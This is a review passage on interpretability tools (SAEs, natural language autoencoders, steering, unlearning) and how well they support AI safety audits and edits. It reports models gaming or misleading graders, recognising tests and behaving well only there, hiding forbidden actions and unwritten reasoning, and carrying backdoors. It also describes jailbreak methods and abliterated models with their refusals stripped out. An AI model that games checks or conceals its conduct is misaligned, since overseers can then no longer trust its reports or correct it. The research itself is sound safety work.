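In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion after the DeepMind team's work on SAEs. They consider SAEs a powerful tool for discovering the unexpected, such as latents that represent whether a model knows facts about a person or thing. They think researchers with a clear target do better to build a dataset for it. But discovery with SAEs still depends on whether the dictionary contains the relevant latent, as the failed agents in the auditing game show.

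### Describing activations in words

A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) reconstructs activations as an SAE does, but it describes each activation in text instead of as a list of latents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic published the method in May 2026. An NLA consists of two language models, both starting as copies of the model under study. The *verbalizer* receives one activation in place of a token and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The *reconstructor*, which has only the lower layers, predicts the original activation from the description.

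The reconstructor learns by ordinary training on its reconstruction error. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement, writing several descriptions of the same activation and becoming more likely to produce those that led to better reconstructions. After training, the NLAs explained 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

This procedure doesn't reward readable or truthful text, so the two models could in principle develop a private code, and some early runs did produce garbled text. The researchers mostly prevent this by first training both models on summaries that Claude wrote. To check for a hidden code, they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information must be in the meaning of the words.

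Editing the text descriptions also provides causal evidence. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to finish a rhyme with "rabbit", the researchers changed the description to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor and steered the model with the difference between the outputs. The edit changed the rhyme about half the time, usually to "mouse" or "house".

The descriptions also contain made-up claims. Given a text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Claims were more often true when they were about the general theme rather than details, or when they recurred over several tokens. Researchers can check claims about a text by reading it, but that doesn't work for a claim that the model suspects a trick, which is the kind that matters most in an audit.

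Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigate the model from the auditing game with various tools. This time, they trained the SAE and the NLA on general text, without the fake documents. Agents with the NLA could identify the root cause even when they couldn't search the training data. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read the NLA's descriptions and found a description of this as a known reward-model bias. SAEs did not reliably help under any conditions. Agents found latents for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connects them.

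This is the clearest direct comparison of the two tools, and the NLA did better. Some of its advantage may come from the verbalizer, which began as a copy of the model under investigation. That copy had already been trained on the fake documents, so its descriptions of the behaviour may have drawn on that training as well as on the activation. This would still help someone auditing a real model, but it makes the descriptions weaker evidence about what the model was computing at that moment. The result also depended on the layer. Descriptions from an NLA two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned specific biases but not reward models. When agents could search only the pretraining text, they found the fake documents almost immediately, and the NLA brought no benefit.

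NLAs also take a lot of compute. The main stage of training one for Google's Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips. Using one means generating about 500 tokens for every activation, so covering every token becomes impractical in transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. An SAE or a probe needs only a small calculation per token and could in principle run all the time.

### Audits of released models

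Anthropic has used both kinds of tool on models it was about to release. Before Claude Sonnet 4.5 was released in 2025, its rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to 0%, largely because it had become better at recognizing tests. According to the model's system card (the safety report that accompanies a release), researchers compared SAE latents from early and late in training and found that latents for fake or suspicious content were among those that had grown most on the test scenarios. This helped to explain the 0% rate, which would otherwise have looked like an improvement in safety.

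In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, latents helped confirm an explanation first suggested by an NLA. The researchers gave Opus a sum to do with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but they had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, which could have been a sign of deception. The NLA descriptions suggested that Opus had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on its own answer. The descriptions mentioned deception or an incorrect result only at the token where Opus gave the answer. A graph of the latents that influenced the answer supported this explanation. A latent for numbers ending in 91, active while Opus read the question, outweighed a latent for numbers ending in 92, active on the tool's output.

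Other findings came from NLAs alone. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language, and the NLA descriptions showed it treating the user as a Russian speaker long before it replied. This led the researchers to look for and find training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers. During its audit, Claude Mythos Preview used macros in a task that prohibited them, then added a variable to indicate that it had used none. The descriptions referred to misleading a grader, although the model had not written anything about doing so.

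The researchers also measured how often Opus 4.6 seemed to suspect it was being tested without saying so. They sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if any of the descriptions referred to an evaluation. By this measure, the model showed suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those it never voiced any. In ordinary coding sessions, the figure was 4%. Making the prompts more realistic tended to lower the rate. These results suggest that the measure is informative, but the researchers warn against treating it as a probability. In a test that tempts the model to commit blackmail, the measure was lower than the rate at which the model openly said it suspected a test.

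The tool-call and language cases are stronger evidence than most laboratory demonstrations because nobody had planted the faults and the researchers confirmed the explanations by other means. In both cases, however, someone had already noticed the odd behaviour, so the tools mainly helped to explain it.

### Two laboratories change their priorities

Google DeepMind's team announced its change of direction in December 2025. It had spent much of 2024 on SAEs and judged its progress by how well they rebuilt activations for a given number of latents. Nanda, Engels and colleagues now consider that measure a mistake, because nobody knew what a given error meant for any practical use. They say the error in dictionary learning "shows no signs of going away", and that most interpretability methods work poorly on long reasoning and on models that act as agents.

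They now choose a problem that matters for safety, find a task on current models that serves as a proxy for it, and try simple methods before complicated ones. One of their main examples is the work on Sonnet 4.5, where a steering vector from a single pair of prompts suppressed the model's awareness of being tested more effectively than SAEs did. They reduced their work on SAEs because the results didn't justify how much the field was investing in them, but they don't consider the technique useless. They also say full reverse-engineering remains a reasonable bet for some researchers.

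Anthropic, where much of the work on dictionary learning began, made a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team mainly used to aim to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. Over the past year it has moved towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards new ways to study model cognition at other levels of abstraction.

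Disappointment plays a smaller part in Lindsey's reasons than in DeepMind's. Developers may become less able to catch problems by reading what a model writes, because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what the models were "thinking" at the time. These are reasons to want tools that read activations, but such tools don't necessarily have to use dictionaries. The J-lens doesn't, and Anthropic described a more reliable version of it in October 2026.

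Some researchers object to the change. In the comments on DeepMind's post, one reader argues that nobody can predict the value of the most important discoveries in advance, and asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin considering only plans that would produce results within ten years. The reader also worries that a new generation of safety researchers is giving up on solving the problem before it knows what a solution would look like. Another replies that most progress comes from small improvements, and that these could reduce the risk substantially. A longtime critic of interpretability welcomes the change, but thinks the disappointing results were foreseeable.

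*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that interpretability research takes extra work that methods using only inputs and outputs don't require. If both kinds of method compete on the same practical tasks, it argues, researchers will keep whichever methods score well, whether or not those methods help anyone understand the model better. The post considers NLAs a bad compromise, because researchers can't trace a description to a particular part of the activation and the verbalizer can make up the thoughts they are trying to monitor.

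The objection is a fair warning about what such competitions select for, but DeepMind's approach allows tasks that test understanding, such as finding the hidden objective in the auditing game or predicting which small change to a prompt will stop a model from deceiving people. Measures that ignored practical use also misled researchers, since in Safe-SAIL the dictionary with the lowest error contained no safety-related latents.

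## Have feature edits made models safer?

An edit is worth using only if it reduces unsafe behaviour, keeps the model useful, and does something that a simpler method could not do equally well. Researchers have tried edits while a finished model runs, during safety tests, during training, and to remove dangerous knowledge. Most of these edits reduced the targeted behaviour, at least in the short run, but the evidence on side effects and on how edits compare with simpler methods is much less favourable.

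### Strengthening refusal

O'Brien and colleagues tried to make Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model with extensive safety training, refuse harmful requests more often. They started with a request for a manual on making a petrol bomb, which the model already refused, and listed the 52 latents that were active on at least two tokens of the refusal. They clamped each latent's activation to 12 on a sample of 250 prompts and chose the latent that increased refusals most.

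The table shows the effect on single prompts, many of them disguised as role-play or hypothetical questions. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, and GSM8K consists of school maths problems.

| Method | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| Safety instruction in the prompt | 69.5% | 18.1% | 68.0% | 83.5% |
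| Latent clamped to 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Latent clamped to 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |
| Latent clamped to 12 on flagged prompts only | 85.9% | 9.1% | 66.2% | 84.7% |

With the latent clamped to 12 on every prompt, the model refused nearly all harmful prompts and most harmless ones. Its MMLU score also fell most of the way to the 25% expected from guessing. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the answers to the tests, so refusals don't explain the drop. The model got more questions wrong and chose option C far more often than before.

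The damage doesn't seem specific to safety edits. Turning up a latent for philosophy instead could lower scores even further, and it led the model to describe Alan Turing as the creator of the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The edit itself is therefore a more likely cause than a conflict between safety and capability.

The safety instruction preserved the model's abilities but increased refusals much less than clamping did. It did better in longer conversations, where another model spends up to ten turns working towards a harmful request. The instruction reduced the success rate of these attacks from 56% to 29%, while the stronger clamp reduced it to 33%. But in another run with what seems to be the same instruction, the attacks succeeded 71% of the time. O'Brien and colleagues think the discrepancy shows how hard it is to use a language model as the judge, so we can't tell from these figures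 which method is better.

Gentler edits worked against one type of attack, in which a program searches for a string of characters that makes the model comply. Clamping two refusal latents to 4 cut the attack's success rate from 54% to 13% and lowered the MMLU score by only 3 points. However, the researchers optimized the strings against the unedited model, and an attacker who could optimize them against the edited one might do better.

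### Editing only when needed

In the last row of the table, the program applied the edit only when a separate classifier flagged the prompt as harmful. This restored nearly all of the lost ability and still raised refusals of harmful prompts by 28 points.

It also makes the edit hard to justify. A developer who trusts the classifier could return a fixed refusal whenever it flags a prompt. That should stop at least as many harmful answers without needing a dictionary, though it might refuse a few more harmless prompts. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a more plausible use for the edit, on prompts the classifier is unsure about.

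Ding, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *REINS*, built the check from latents as well. They average a prompt's latent values and compare the result with a pattern that distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones. If the match is close enough, they make two edits:

- They let the unedited model begin its answer, use attribution to find the latents that support a harmful continuation, and set those latents to zero.
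- They turn up latents for refusing, but only for the first part of the answer.

Both edits were necessary. Suppressing the harmful latents alone often produced a safe answer that wasn't clearly a refusal, while strengthening refusal alone left many harmful answers.

The researchers tested this on 900 harmful requests disguised as ordinary tasks, such as a request for money laundering help posed as a question about crowdfunding a film. The share of harmful answers from Qwen3.5-4B-Base fell from 90% to 27%, and clear refusals rose from 4% to 63%. Their version of O'Brien and colleagues' method left 65% of answers harmful and turned 19% into degenerate text.

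The check had little effect on safety but greatly reduced side effects. When applied to every prompt, the edits changed 26.4% of outputs outside the safety target and lowered the score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, from 50.0% to 45.4%. With the check, they changed 0.1% of those outputs, and the score was 49.9%. The edits had also increased refusals of harmless prompts on similar subjects, and the check brought these back close to the original level.

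This is good evidence that a developer can confine the side effects of an SAE edit, but weaker evidence that anyone should use one. The main experiments used small base models, which haven't been trained in the usual way to answer users, and compared REINS only with other SAE methods. Ding and colleagues would need to add REINS to a model with ordinary safety training to show how much it contributes. Over a quarter of the answers were still harmful after the edit.

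Some edits don't work. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. They steered along a direction built from six questions that Anthropic had used to detect such models, but this worked no better than steering in random directions. As in AxBench, a direction that is good for detection can be useless for control. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but someone worried about a hidden backdoor wouldn't know its trigger.

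Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers, so a stable MMLU score is not enough to show that an edit is harmless.

### Making a test more informative

In Anthropic's best-known safety edit, researchers deliberately made a model behave worse. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown a 0% rate of misaligned behaviour in tests. To check that result, the researchers removed from its activations a direction representing awareness of being tested, then ran the tests again. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the rate rose to roughly 8%.

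The direction that worked best came from a single pair of contrasting prompts rather than from SAE latents, even though researchers had hoped dictionaries would provide cleaner directions for concepts.

The edit improved the test but not Sonnet itself, because subtracting the direction left the model's weights unchanged. The developers learned from it that the 0% had been misleading. Without the edit, they might have believed that they had solved the problem and released a model that behaved well only when a situation looked like a test.

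The 8% isn't a reliable estimate of how often Sonnet would misbehave in real use. It could be too low, because the edit only partly suppressed the model's awareness. It could also be too high, if the edit caused some of the misbehaviour by disrupting the model. Nanda and colleagues consider this the central difficulty with such experiments. One check is to push the activations equally far in random directions. If misbehaviour rises as much as it did with the edit, the cause is probably general disruption.

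More realistic tests would be a simpler remedy, but they think it will be very difficult to make tests realistic enough to fool future models. This is therefore one of the few safety problems where an edit has a clear advantage over the usual alternatives. Side effects also matter less because no user talks to the edited model.

### Steering a model while it learns

Editing features during training can change what a model learns, so the finished model may not need editing. Much of this work is meant to prevent emergent misalignment.

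One approach, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, is to remove unwanted concepts while fine-tuning. Researchers first choose a direction d for the concept, which can come from an SAE. At every training step, they then replace each activation x with

x − (x · d)d.

The activation now has no component along d, so later layers receive nothing from that direction. Because strengthening the concept can't make the training answers more likely, the training algorithm doesn't favor changes that strengthen it. After training, the researchers stop removing the direction.

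*Preventive steering*, which Chen and colleagues proposed the same year, instead adds the unwanted direction during training. Suppose training on examples with a lot of flattery would raise the model's reading on a flattery direction from 1 to 4. If the developer adds 3 units of that direction at every step, the reading is already 4, so the weights don't have to change much to fit the examples. When the developer stops adding it after training, the reading should fall back to about 1. This method doesn't require a dictionary, because its directions, called *persona vectors*, come from contrasting examples with and without a trait.

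Chen and Arditi recommended preventive steering because it preserved MMLU scores. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it affected refusals. The researchers fine-tuned three models on sycophantic answers and, separately, on answers with made-up facts. Without steering, fine-tuning raised the score for the targeted trait to between 89% and 100%. The table shows the results with the strongest steering they tried. The last two columns give the success rate of attacks from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests.

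| Model | Trait | Trait score with steering | Attack success without steering | Attack success with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophancy | 28% | 8% | 12% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Hallucination | 95% | 61% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Sycophancy | 60% | 20% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hallucination | 77% | 72% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Sycophancy | 76% | 48% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Hallucination | 70% | 91% | 6% |

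Preventive steering only partly suppressed the traits. When used against hallucination, it improved refusals far more than it reduced hallucination, perhaps because fine-tuning on made-up facts had weakened the models' refusals and steering counteracted this. MMLU scores hardly changed, so a developer who measured only general ability would have missed the effect.

The results for sycophancy show why one safety test isn't enough. In the largest model, success on HarmBench stayed the same, but compliance with unsafe prompts in another test rose from 42% to 59%. On a third test, the model's score for harmful answers fell from 67% to 61%. Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

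They also subtracted the vectors from the original models while those models ran. This brought the trait scores below 6%, usually without making the text incoherent. But the original models started at 4–34%, so the comparison doesn't show which method works better.

### Blocking latents during fine-tuning

In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) used SAE latents to prevent emergent misalignment. They first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to give wrong financial advice, which also made it misaligned on other subjects. They then found the latents whose activations had changed most and tested each by steering. They kept those that could make the original model misaligned when steered in one direction and repair the misaligned model when steered in the other, without making too many answers incoherent.

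They then started again from the original model and added a penalty to the training loss. For a latent that rises with misalignment, the penalty at each token is

λ × ReLU(f − f₀)²,

where f is the latent's value in the model being trained and f₀ is its value in a frozen copy of the original. If f₀ is 2 and f rises to 5, the penalty is 9λ. If f falls to 1, there is no penalty. Latents that fall with misalignment get the reverse treatment. The model remains free to change in every other way.

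The researchers fine-tuned models on six kinds of bad answers, including wrong legal advice and insecure code, while penalizing the latents they had found from financial advice. A strong penalty reduced emergent misalignment by 93% on average. The share of incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and performance on the training task fell by about 4%. Because that task was to give bad answers, the models had to learn a harmful habit in one subject without spreading it to others, which is harder than staying safe while learning something harmless.

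Ustaomeroglu and Qu report that blocking balances safety and usefulness better than several alternatives, including penalizing changes to the model's outputs, altering the training prompts, and preventive steering. This is some of the best evidence that SAE latents can improve safety training, because it covers both side effects and competing methods. A developer who knows that the data are bad could remove them, so blocking would be more useful when nobody can identify the bad examples. However, the researchers needed a clearly misaligned model to find the latents to block.

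Misalignment returned despite the penalty when fine-tuning continued for much longer. The researchers found signs that other features or layers had begun to produce the same behaviour. Critics of training on features had described this risk, and the result suggests that blocking a few latents at one layer can delay a behaviour without ruling it out.

### Hiding knowledge or removing it

Developers may want to remove certain knowledge from a trained model, such as knowledge about biological weapons. Methods for doing this are called *unlearning* methods. Researchers commonly test them on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects related to weapons and cyberattacks. A successful method lowers the model's WMDP score to about 25%, the score expected from guessing, without changing its scores on other tests.

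In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024), Farrell, Lau and Conmy edited SAE latents in two small Gemma models and tested them on 1,273 biology questions. Editing a single biology-related latent could make a model fail some of the questions, with few side effects in other subjects. But setting a latent to zero was ineffective, so the researchers had to push it to negative values. Zeroing may have failed because it removes only the part of the concept that the latent covers, while the rest remains in other latents and the reconstruction error.

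Using several latents at once removed more topics, but the side effects were at least as large as those of RMU, a standard method. RMU briefly trains the model's weights to scramble its activations on dangerous text, and it doesn't need a dictionary. By contrast, *Don’t Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) describes clamping latents in Gemma 2 2B to make the model worse at answering harmful questions, and reports that its performance on harmless ones held up.

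However, a low score doesn't show that the knowledge is gone. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* describes a stricter test. Researchers teach the model some of the facts it should have forgotten, then ask about others that can't be inferred from them, such as the years of unrelated events. If the model gets these right, the information must still have been in its weights. None of the techniques tested in 2024 removed a significant fraction of the information.

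Evidence from neurons supports the same conclusion. Shone and Dunlap examined public models that other researchers had trained to forget knowledge about cyberattacks. They conclude that most of the methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it. The technology outlet 新智元 (2026), in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活*, reports that 14 of 23 such models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had known before. The standard test, which asks for a letter from A to D, had missed this. The researchers found it by comparing the probabilities of the full answers. They also compared each model's neurons with those of the original to study how the training had suppressed the answers.

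Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) describes a similar gap. Standard tests suggested that a model had forgotten specific information, but researchers could still elicit it by changing the questions and using strategic prompts.

SAE clamping is even easier to reverse than these methods because it leaves the weights unchanged. Anyone with an open-weight model can run it without the clamp. A company that keeps its weights private can enforce the clamp, but some prompts may get around it. In that setting, hiding knowledge can still reduce harm, much as refusal does, as long as nobody mistakes it for removal.

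A more thorough option is to decide before training where a model will store certain knowledge. Anthropic's GRAM method routes what the model learns about each chosen subject into a separate, removable module during training. In tests with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a little-used programming language, deleting a module removed the ability about as well as never training on the subject, without hurting general performance. Retraining the model to restore the deleted knowledge was about as hard as teaching it to a model that had never seen the data.

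GRAM lets a developer remove one ability from a model and keep the rest, which is close to what supporters hoped feature editing would do. But it gives the model separate parts in advance instead of finding them afterwards. It can't help with a model that already exists or with a danger that nobody listed before training. Anthropic has not used it in a production model.

### Edits in released models

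No developer appears to have announced a frontier model that ships with safety-related feature edits. A company could release one without saying so, but the public record contains only experiments, audits and demonstrations. The closest case is Golden Gate Claude, a one-day demonstration unrelated to safety.

Anthropic's current plans don't focus on such edits either. Lindsey says the interpretability team's main practical aims are to monitor for misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into words and to find the causes of unwanted behaviour. Both involve reading activations, and a developer can respond to the findings by changing the training.

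Fine-tuning and prompt classifiers have practical advantages over feature edits. They already fit into the way companies build and run their models. Feature editing requires a new search for suitable latents in each model, and Duan found that the measurements that predict side effects differ between models. An edit that runs all the time also has to work in every conversation, including long ones that researchers never tested.

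Edited models are common among open-weight releases, but people have used these edits far more often to remove safeguards than to add them. Harabor and colleagues count over 9,000 models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, with "abliterated" in their names. Their makers, mostly individuals, have removed the direction for refusal so that the models will agree to almost any request. Some of these models have been downloaded millions of times, and AI safety researchers use some of them to test defences.
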